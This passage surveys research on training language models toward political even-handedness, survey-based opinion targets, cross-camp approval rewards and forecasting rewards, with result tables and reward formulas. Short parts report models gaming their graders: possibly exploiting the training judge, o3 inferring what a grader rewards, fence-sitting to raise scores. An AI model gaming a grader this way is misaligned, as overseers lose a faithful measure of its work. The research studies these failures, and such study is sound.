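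Multiplication reduces the incentive to fence-sit but doesn't remove it. If fewer than one in nine substantive attempts were balanced, fence-sitting would still score higher on average. It also scores higher than a strongly slanted argument, however good that argument is.

The directed prompts further discourage evasion, since refusing one loses 2 points and the best response earns 2. But training on this half alone would teach the model to adopt whatever slant a request invites. Phan and colleagues mix the two halves in one training run so that each limits the other's failure.

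### What the training changed

To measure the result, Phan and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Combining each pair with five wordings and four judgments (good, bad, right, wrong) gives 1,000 paired requests. For *sentiment consistency*, a judge reads both responses together and reports no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. *Helpfulness consistency* is the average helpfulness of individual responses. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both, so this metric does not measure consistency despite its name.

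| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 48.6% | 24.4% |

The last row shows the pattern expected from fence-sitting. Claude 3 Opus was more balanced than any of the newer commercial models run without added instructions, but much less helpful. The row above shows a smaller tradeoff of the same kind. Adding Anthropic's instructions to the prompt increased balance but reduced helpfulness, leaving their average almost unchanged, whereas training increased both.

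A model can score 61.5% and still show plenty of bias. It would get that score if the judge found slight bias in about three out of four pairs and none in the rest.

The trained model could also have learned to produce answers that its judge scores highly instead of becoming more balanced. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in training, so Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for the reported results and then repeated the scoring with three other models, including Gemini. The trained model's sentiment consistency ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% across the judges, and it had the best average under every judge. Gemini gave it 56.6% for consistency, less than GPT-5.5 did, so there is no sign that the model learned to exploit Gemini in particular. But all four judges were language models, and they may miss the same problems that human readers would notice.

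One of the five test wordings also matches the directed training prompts. The gains on the other four were about as large, but a harder check comes from three tests that Phan and colleagues did not design the training around.

- On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, described below, the model rose from 82% to 98%.
- A second test infers from forced choices how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to a given number in another. Before training, its valuations of people with different political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by a factor of about 28 on average. Afterwards the factor was about 5. Valuations by race and religion also became more equal.
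- In a third test, the model chose between pairs of US policy proposals. On an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0. (Another language model simulated the politicians' choices, so their positions are approximate.)

The policy test also shows that even-handed writing is a poor guide to a model's own choices. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on even-handedness, but its policy choices put it at −8.0, close to the untrained Qwen model.

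### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 US topics. The requests cover nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader model reads both responses and chooses whether the first is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

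Two equally useless responses could pass this test, so Anthropic scores refusals and hedging separately from even-handedness. The reward of Phan and colleagues combines all three into one number.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, whose sentiment consistency in the table above is only 39.3%. Part of that gap comes from configuration, since Phan and colleagues measured 90% for the same model on Anthropic's test. Most of it probably comes from what the graders look for, so neither percentage can be interpreted without its rubric. One grader checks whether two responses are about equally helpful, while the other looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as demanding more proof from one side. Anthropic acknowledges that any model will look less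 even-handed as a test covers more dimensions, and that it chose a middle course.

The graders agreed fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, gave the same even-handedness verdict as GPT-5 for 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed for 85%. But high agreement is easy to reach by chance when most pairs count as even-handed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.55 for Claude and GPT-5.

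According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when grading even though one response only observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. A developer who trained a model with the more lenient grader would reward it for giving a noncommittal answer to whichever side's request it was less inclined to fulfill.

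### What the developers ask for

Anthropic evaluates its models with paired prompts but trains them by rewarding responses that fit written character traits, including one about answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under its constitution, Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude turn off this balanced approach, for example in an app for debate practice.

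OpenAI's policy document, the Model Spec, sets out its neutrality goals under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test built on realistic ChatGPT conversations. Phan and colleagues point out that the test scores individual responses for five kinds of bias and doesn't compare how much help each side receives.

Developers have political and ethical reasons to publish such work. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic promoted its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI".

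These standards conflict over what counts as fence-sitting. If asked to "Tell me about gun control", a model that follows Anthropic's policy would lay out the main positions without giving its own opinion. The sentiment judge in Political Consistency Training would classify that response as verdict avoidance and give it at most a third of the available reward. Before using either method, a developer has to decide whether a good response to an open political question should include a verdict.

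### Naming the grader in the prompt

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the developer knows that the feedback is slanted but cannot fix it. The paper proposes describing the slant to the model during training, then describing a fair evaluator to the model when people use it.

They generated political texts from four editorial viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Prompts on the same side as the viewpoint got strong responses, and prompts on the other side got weak ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the texts, with each prompt naming the viewpoint from which an evaluator would judge the response. At test time, the prompt named a viewpoint absent from training, "UNBIASED". They also trained two comparison models on the same texts, one without the viewpoint labels and one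 with the labels shuffled.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on the slanted texts | 82.0% |

Correct labels reversed a little under half of the loss caused by the slanted texts. Harris and colleagues caution that the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, may give higher scores to writing in the style of the related model that wrote the training texts. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because all three trained models learned from the same texts. Developers should still leave slanted data out when they can, since the model without this training did best by far, although it also refused more often.

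This experiment trained the model by imitation. A second used reinforcement learning on the task of checking a user's answer to a one-digit sum. Training often rewarded the model for agreeing with a wrong answer, and a label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, when the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label in only six of them.

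To the objection that a model may not believe in an evaluator unlike any it met in training, Harris and colleagues reply that the model has reason to take any information about its evaluator seriously, though they remain unsure. They also argue that describing flawed feedback accurately is easier than giving flawless feedback. That is plausible for a known slant, but a developer cannot label a bias that nobody has noticed. The method also strengthens the habit that Højmark and colleagues found in o3, of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. In the political experiment, the model's even-handedness rose and fell with the label in the prompt.

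### Who decides what counts as the other side

Every matched pair depends on someone's judgment that two things are counterparts. The list that Phan and colleagues use pairs empathy with logic, meditation with prayer, and the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. It also pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the test asks the model to argue that each is good. People on the left who talk about systemic racism believe it exists and is bad. A model that praises individualism more readily than systemic racism has not taken a side in that dispute, but the judge may record an asymmetry.

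The training prompts have the same problem. The model that wrote them was given examples that include a request to criticize aggressive climate policies alongside a request to criticize climate change denial, which is the rejection of a scientific finding rather than a policy.

Phan and colleagues say that the left and right labels serve only to construct comparisons, and that covert bias is a pattern across many responses, so any one pair matters less. This argument works better for comparing models than for judging how biased a single model is. Every model faces the same doubtful pairs, so those pairs may not change how the models rank. But sentiment consistency counts an asymmetry in either direction as a fault, so poor pairings lower a model's score instead of canceling out.

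### The midpoint is also a conclusion

This grading scheme makes the midpoint between the anchors the correct answer. To earn all 12 points on "Tell me about rent control", a response must reach a real verdict and fall halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing account. If a model weighs the studies fairly and comes down firmly against rent control, its response may resemble the right anchor and earn 6 or 3. The judge looks for rhetorical techniques, so it might recognize a fair argument with a firm conclusion and rate it as balanced. But its scale runs from left-wing to right-wing, and its instructions do little to distinguish a slanted argument from a fair one that ends on one side.

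This goes beyond Phan and colleagues' initial definition of bias, because the anchors reward a position. Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistent treatment, not as holding a strong view, so a person who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats. The shift from −8.1 to −5.0 on the policy test suggests that the training affected the model's choices as well as the way it responded, although no reward depended on choosing between policies.

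The midpoint also depends on the anchors. If the left anchor is at −4 on a scale of opinion and the right anchor is at +8, the rewarded position is +2. Phan and colleagues checked whether the two anchors clearly differed, which was true of 94% of Gemini's pairs but only 12% of GPT-5.5's. They did not check whether the two were equally far from the center, and they acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any asymmetry. Having people write and label the anchors might help, but those people would also have to agree on where the center is.

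The discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* raises the objection in a general form. A model that scored in the exact middle of a political compass could be neutral or biased toward centrism. Phan and colleagues partly agree, noting that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly instead, but that would replace one answer key with another.

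Defenders of the midpoint still have good replies. Phan and colleagues argue that their reward acts only on the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone. Refusing to choose a target also doesn't produce a neutral model, since Qwen3-14B leaned left on the policy test before anyone trained it for balance. A published target is at least open to criticism. Anthropic similarly concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. These are reasons for a company to want moderate conduct from a product that millions of people with opposing views use, but they aren't evidence that moderate conclusions are more often correct.

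### When the evidence favors one side

Equal treatment can mean applying the same standard to both sides or producing equally strong cases for them. The two differ when the evidence strongly favors one side. Suppose ten sound studies support one policy and two support its rival. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, a model can argue for either policy with equal effort, and the reader knows the essay is one-sided. If she asks what research supports each policy, an honest model will have much more to report about the first.

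Anthropic's test includes both kinds of request. On requests for arguments, its grader compares the statistics, examples and expert testimony in the two responses, so it could mark the honest pair as uneven. A model trained on that verdict could improve its score by exaggerating the two studies or leaving out some of the ten.

Both groups' written standards address the problem. Anthropic's grader counts accuracy when it compares explanations, and its policy calls for multiple perspectives only where consensus is lacking. Political Consistency Training tells its judges to treat false balance, which gives a fringe view the same weight as a consensus, as a form of bias. The sentiment judge's instructions can therefore conflict, because the reward is still highest at the midpoint. The filter that selected the training topics required strong disagreement and a left-right divide, but it did not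 require the evidence to be close to evenly matched. Neither group reports a separate test of whether the model stays accurate on questions where the facts clearly favor one side. A developer could run one by adding matched requests on such questions and checking that the model's account of the facts stays the same after training.

### Balanced responses and open reasoning

Even a perfect score for symmetry would not show that the model had deliberated, because a reward that peaks at the midpoint favors a moderate verdict whatever verdict the considerations support. A model could learn to rationalize by choosing a moderate verdict first and then collecting equal numbers of points for each side.

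The evaluations also reveal little about reasoning. Anthropic ran its main test on Claude with extended thinking turned off, and found no significant improvement when it turned thinking on. The shopkeepers' adviser could pass such a test by writing the shopkeepers a memo against closing the high street and a cycling club a memo in favor, with equal care and the same number of studies in each. A judge who compared the memos would find no asymmetry, but still wouldn't know whether any study could have changed the adviser's mind.

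## Grading against how people's judgments divide

Political Consistency Training aims for a point midway between two essays that a language model wrote. A developer could instead survey a sample of people on the contested question and reward the model for reproducing how their answers divide. The target would then be a set of shares, such as 70% yes and 30% no, which a survey can measure without establishing who is right.

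### A 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of a city's residents favor a rent cap and 30% oppose it. A simple reward draws one resident at random and pays 1 if the model's answer matches hers. If the model says yes with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

Every increase in $q$ raises the reward, so the best policy is to say yes every time, which gives an average reward of 0.7. Saying yes 70% of the time would give only 0.58. A model trained on this reward therefore learns to ignore the residents' disagreement, even though the training data contain it.

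The developer can instead ask for the probability $p$ that the drawn resident says yes, and apply a *Brier penalty*, the squared difference between $p$ and her answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). The expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = 0.21 + (p-0.7)^2$$

| Stated probability of yes | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

The Brier penalty is lowest when the estimate is 0.7, the true share. It is a proper scoring rule, so it favors an honest estimate. Developers also use it to grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. The grader can use one resident's answer per training step instead of the full survey, because the draws average out.

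### Varying the answers or stating the shares

Sometimes a developer wants a model's answers to vary as people's do, for instance to simulate a thousand voters. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze a reward for this in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Each attempt earns twice the share of people who gave its answer, minus the fraction of the other attempts in its group that gave the same answer. A model that maximizes the group's average reward gives each answer as often as people do.

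GRPO, the group comparison that DeepSeek used, doesn't train a model to match how people's judgments divide. Take two attempts at the rent question. If both say yes, each earns 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, and subtracting the group average leaves nothing to reinforce. The same happens if both say no. If the attempts differ, yes earns 1.4 and no earns 0.6, so training reinforces yes. Because it never reinforces no, the model ends up always saying yes. Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it. By the paper's formula, a model trained with 16 attempts per question would settle at 93% yes, and no group size would bring it below 90%.

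This happens because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average. An attempt that repeats another's answer lowers the other's reward, and the resulting drop in the average counts in the repeating attempt's favor. Gao, Shi and colleagues propose an alternative that credits each attempt with what it adds to the whole group's reward. They tested both methods on a 9-billion-parameter model with survey questions from many countries, using two attempts per question. GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answers and the shares of people who chose each answer from 0.20 to 0.49, while the alternative cut it to 0.08.

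That works for simulating an electorate, but it would work poorly for giving advice. If a resident asked whether the city should cap rents, the model would pick yes or no at random and then argue for it. The argument would be a rationalization either way, because the random draw would already have fixed the conclusion. The resident would learn more from a model that told her how opinion in the city divides and what each side argues.

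Averaging stated probabilities before scoring them can hide the same lottery. Suppose 70% of people judge the answer to be yes, and a model is certain of yes in 70% of its attempts and certain of no in the rest. Its average probability of yes is 0.7, which looks perfect, but each user sees only one attempt. If the grader scores the attempts separately, the expected penalty is 0.42, twice that of a model that always states 0.7. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends separately scoring the probabilities that follow each chain of thought.

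They compared the two approaches on *ChaosNLI*, a dataset in which 100 people judged each item. In the part they used, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scoring attempts separately made the model's probabilities nearly identical across attempts. It also brought both the single attempts and their average closer to the share of people who chose each answer.

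### Whether reasoning helps predict disagreement

A model might better estimate how people's judgments divide if it reasons first, because it can consider how different people would see the question. But reasoning models are trained mostly on questions with one right answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes their estimates worse. They asked models what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a given emotion in it, or prefer a particular chatbot reply.

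They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The hardest items were those on which a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual shares on those items, across all five datasets and model sizes.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
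|---|---|---|
| Chat model, answering directly | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, with chain of thought | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1 family | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The R1 models did better than chat models that answered directly without examples, but worse than chat models that reasoned. They beat their counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons on these divided items. On randomly chosen items, where annotators agreed more often, the results were mixed. Making the R1 models think longer rarely helped.

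Reasoning itself is probably not the cause, since a chain of thought helped the chat models. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable answers makes models look for a single answer. They read 40 cases in which R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took annotators' different backgrounds into account.

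But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The four smaller R1 models learned by imitating R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of their own, and the two families differ in other ways too.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the answer probabilities of seven reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after they reasoned. For nearly all the models, reasoning moved these probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose each answer. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the researchers didn't compare reasoning models with chat models.

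They then gave each model the chains of thought the others had written. The choice of chain of thought explained about 99% of the variation in how often the top answer was correct, but only 9% to 22% of the variation in distance from the human shares. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model was reading. The written reasoning determined which answer came first, but the weight each model gave the other answers came mainly from its existing tendencies. If contested questions work the same way, a chain of thought that discusses both sides of rent control is weak evidence that the model's "70%" came from the discussion.

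Models seem to respond to an item's difficulty. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 wrote longer chains of thought on items people were less certain about (a correlation of 0.50). But people's judgments matched one another better than they matched even the pooled estimates of all the models tested.

Data on how people divide help more. Ni and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on thousands of annotators' labels, and its average error on the divided items was 0.156, lower than any figure in the table. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the share of respondents who gave each answer in US opinion surveys, using a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper. On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from the public's answers was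 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model across the dataset. As a side effect, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the right shares

A proper scoring rule sets the right target for the answer, but it might not improve the reasoning before it. Gao, Hu and colleagues tested this in an exploratory experiment on ChaosNLI. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote a short chain of thought and then gave probabilities. The reward was a Brier score that compared those probabilities each time with one randomly drawn annotator's label. They did not reward the chain of thought itself.

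Gao, Hu and colleagues then trained the model for 400 more steps in three ways. One version reinforced chains of thought that led to a good Brier score. Another reinforced chains of thought followed by an answer that matched the drawn annotator's. The third still gave the reasoning no reward. They predicted that the Brier reward would bring the model closest to the annotators.

| Reward for the reasoning | Divergence from the annotators' shares |
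|---|---|
| None, before the extra steps | 0.0673 |
| None, after the extra steps | 0.0675 |
| Brier score | 0.0649 |
| Matching one annotator | 0.0628 |

The prediction failed. The matching reward did slightly better, but only in two of three training runs, and the difference was within the variation between runs.

This is consistent with the 70/30 calculation. In all three versions, the Brier score still trained the answer probabilities directly, and only the reasoning term of the gradient changed. Different chains of thought also led to almost the same probabilities, so neither reward had much to select between. Models trained with a matching reward to answer without reasoning collapsed to the most common label, as the calculation predicts.

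An earlier version of the work reported that a model trained with separate Brier scores largely stopped reasoning. Its divergence was 0.075, compared with 0.074 for a model trained to answer directly. The researchers considered this sensible, since reasoning didn't help on the task. But it means a developer can't count on a reward for accurate shares to produce deliberation, because a model may learn how people divide without weighing their arguments.

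### Predicting one person's stance

The target can also be a single person. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* explores whether "digital twins" could one day vote on people's behalf. The researchers used recorded stances on policy questions to train a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. They then tested each model on questions left out of its training, 12 for each candidate or voter and 30 for each party.

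The reward for each attempt was

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{format}} - 0.01\,|L - L^*|$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the model's stance matches the recorded one, $R_{\text{format}}$ counts up to four correctly placed layout tags, and $L$ and $L^*$ are the actual and desired lengths of the reasoning in tokens. A perfect layout therefore earns as much as the right stance, and missing the desired length by 100 tokens costs as much. The content of the reasoning earns nothing.

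The survey records contain stances but no reasoning to imitate. For the Swiss and American models, the researchers therefore had another language model write arguments for and against each policy, and first trained the models to imitate these arguments. The table gives macro-F1 scores for Magistral 24B, the largest model they tested. Macro-F1 gives every possible stance equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

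| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | US voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers in the prompt, no training | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Imitation only | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.6 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning did best in eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on American voters, where imitation alone scored 42.8 and the combination 40.7. The table shows that reinforcement learning added something to imitation, but despite the paper's title, it doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning. The models trained only by imitation also wrote out reasoning, and the combined method had 800 extra training steps. Measuring the benefit of reasoning would require a comparison with models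 that had the same training but didn't write out reasoning.

The gains were uneven across the political spectrum. With Llama, the models of left-wing Swiss candidates were clearly more accurate than those of centrist and right-wing ones, and the pattern was weaker in the German and American data. Neutral stances were especially hard to predict, and right-wing American voters gave them most often.

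To test whether the base model's leanings were responsible, the researchers reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and trained new models. Accuracy fell for left-wing candidates and rose for right-wing ones, but the reversed right-wing candidates were still harder to predict than the original left-wing ones. The base model's bias therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

Progressive arguments in the imitation data made the models of right-wing candidates less accurate without consistently helping those of left-wing candidates, and conservative arguments had the reverse effect.

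The written reasoning usually supported the stance that followed it. One right-wing American voter had agreed that it is not a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. Before training, Llama's answer was to disagree, with an argument for a level playing field. After training, its answer was to agree, on the grounds that some inequality is needed to encourage hard work. But the model of a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might help spread nuclear weapons, an argument the researchers thought unlikely in that context. Another model's answer to a question about same-sex marriage drifted to street prostitution.

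A reader can use such reasoning to check whether the model stayed on the subject and whether its argument fits its answer, but not to learn why the voter holds her view. The survey never recorded the voter's reasons, and any argument that ended in her stance received the same reward. A digital twin that presented these arguments as hers would be inventing her reasons. The experiment also didn't test whether the arguments produced the model's answers.

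### Answers that opposing camps accept

People who disagree may still want a statement they can all accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, drafts such statements for small groups. After each member writes an opinion on a political question, one model drafts several group statements and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The members criticize it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more than half the time.

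Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on the social network X, uses a related standard. It publishes a note when people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. In simplified form, it models each rating as

$$\text{rating} = i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, $f_n$ is the note's slant, and $i_n$ is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints don't explain. Suppose the raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and 80% belong to the first.

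| Note | Approval in the larger camp | Approval in the smaller camp | Overall approval | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.50 |
| Acceptable to both | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 |

Rewarding overall approval would favor the partisan note, while rewarding $i_n$ would favor the other one. In 2025, members of the Community Notes team and academic researchers proposed using the community's ratings to train models that write notes, an approach they called reinforcement learning from community feedback.

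Such a reward removes the incentive that Eshuijs and colleagues found in their political conversations, where a model scored well by agreeing with whichever user it was talking to. On factual questions, it can also provide some evidence of accuracy. If the camp that a note reflects badly on approves 60% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones, its approval triples the odds that the note is accurate. If the camp that the note reflects well on approves 90% of accurate notes and 80% of inaccurate ones, its approval raises the odds by only an eighth.

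That argument is weaker for disputes about values, where there may be no accurate answer for approval to indicate. Agreement then shows that both camps find the statement acceptable, which may be all that a group writing a joint declaration needs. But "The city should treat tenants and landlords fairly" could win approval from both camps without helping anyone decide about a rent cap. To discourage such evasive answers, a developer could multiply cross-camp approval by a separate helpfulness score, as Phan and colleagues did with balance. The two camps may also share a mistake, and people whose views don't fit the main divide may have little influence on the score.

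### Popularity is not truth

The main objection to all these targets is that they measure what people think, and people can be wrong. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A grader that treated those shares as the probability that such marriages are acceptable would have rewarded nearly opposite answers in the two years.

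The objection applies even when the model predicts the shares perfectly. Suppose it finds a decisive argument against rent control that no resident has heard. Its best estimate of the share in favor is still 70%, so the reward gives it no reason to change its answer. By the definition used here, a model that bases its own verdict on that estimate isn't deliberating, because better considerations on the other side wouldn't change its conclusion.

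The developer also has to decide whose judgments count. Tenants, landlords and economists may divide very differently on a rent cap. *Jury learning*, a method covered by the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer assemble a jury from them. This makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which jury is right.

Averaging a divided group's ratings can also produce a score that few of the raters gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined repeated human ratings of chatbot responses. The correctness ratings formed separate clusters for about 28% of the responses, and for 24% they were split between low and high scores, with few in the middle. Some of this disagreement was probably error, since the raters were judging correctness, and a model trained to match the full spread of ratings would learn to reproduce the errors too.

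The spread is still the right target when the question is about people. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure. An accurate estimate of the split answers her question. Similarly, if 60 of 100 readers take an ambiguous sentence to imply something and 40 don't, a writer who wants to be understood needs to know about both groups.

A developer can also use predicted disagreement to decide where not to reward a conclusion. If annotators would divide almost evenly on whether a post is hateful, rewarding the majority label would train the model to be certain about a case that people find doubtful. The developer can leave that case out of training, score the probability the model states, or send the post to human reviewers.

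## Training on questions that can be settled

A developer who leaves evenly divided cases out of training could go further and leave every disputed verdict ungraded. The model would then earn reward only on questions that events eventually settle, such as whether a bill will pass. This training should reward looking for contrary evidence and stating honest odds. The developer hopes that these habits will carry over to contested questions such as rent control and free will, where training has not rewarded either side. Experiments show that training on resolved questions makes models better forecasters, but the hope that the habits carry over is still supported mostly by argument.

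### Learning from resolved forecasts

Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow, so developers use events that have already happened but that the model could not have read about. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. The model received only articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. A second model with access to later news determined what had happened, and a proper scoring rule converted the probability and the outcome into a reward.

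On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's average Brier penalty fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model did barely better than always answering 50%, which would give a penalty of 0.25. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

Three of the same researchers had earlier trained a 14-billion-parameter model using questions from the prediction market Polymarket. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's penalty on 1,265 later questions fell from 0.215 before training to 0.192 after, compared with 0.151 for the market's own prices.

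They also found that dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek's group comparison does, can make a model overconfident. A model trained that way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some of the reasoning became ungrammatical or switched between English and Chinese.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain the overconfidence. Let $q_k$ be the real probability of outcome $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the attempts' scores if $k$ happens. With large groups of attempts, dividing by the standard deviation trains the model toward

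$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. The spread of Brier scores is then 3/7 as large if the event happens as it is if the event doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives extra weight to the times it happens, which raises the target from 70% to 84%. When the model reaches 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it keeps rising toward certainty.

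*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on scaling up such training, treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model isn't really searching and reasoning. But the formula shows that the algorithm alone could push well-reasoned estimates to the extremes.

Ye and colleagues trained a model that also had to find its own evidence. It searched a dated news archive, made a forecast, and returned to the same event on later dates, with each forecast scored against the outcome. They divide its shortfall from an ideal forecaster into an information gap, caused by evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, caused by odds that don't fit the evidence it did find. Rewarding forecasts for accuracy could discourage some motivated reasoning, because a forecaster who looked for faults only in unwelcome studies, as the shopkeepers' adviser did,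 would lose points on average.

After training on 1,028 events, the model's average penalty on 230 new ones fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the penalty adds up errors over all possible outcomes, so the figures are not comparable with those above. When the researchers swapped evidence between models, they found that both searching and reporting had improved.

Forecasting rewards can also discourage a model from guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter model to give one answer and a probability for open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Under a proper scoring rule alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 points on average under that rule, so the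 model gained little by guessing. Chandak and colleagues added 1 point for a correct answer, which raises the average to 0.11 without changing which probability is best to state. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers.

### What a single outcome teaches about reasoning

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Suppose careful reasoning picks the right side of a yes-or-no question 65% of the time and careless reasoning 50%. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the proof by Wen and colleagues is 0.15, compared with 0.7 in the mathematics example, so the model needs many more questions to learn the difference between careful and careless reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can even teach a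 model to rationalize outcomes.

The evidence on how training affects reasoning habits is mixed. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that the share of answers using an explicit forecasting model, as counted by an automated evaluator, rose from 25% to 96% after training, without any prompting to use one. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training and still received rewards, while a model that had first imitated worked examples kept writing coherent reasoning.

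Even in people, better-looking reasoning doesn't prove better judgment. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 forecasters randomly assigned to training in probability with 199 who had none. The trained group used more statistical reasoning in their explanations, but their forecasts were not reliably more accurate.

### How far the habits carry over

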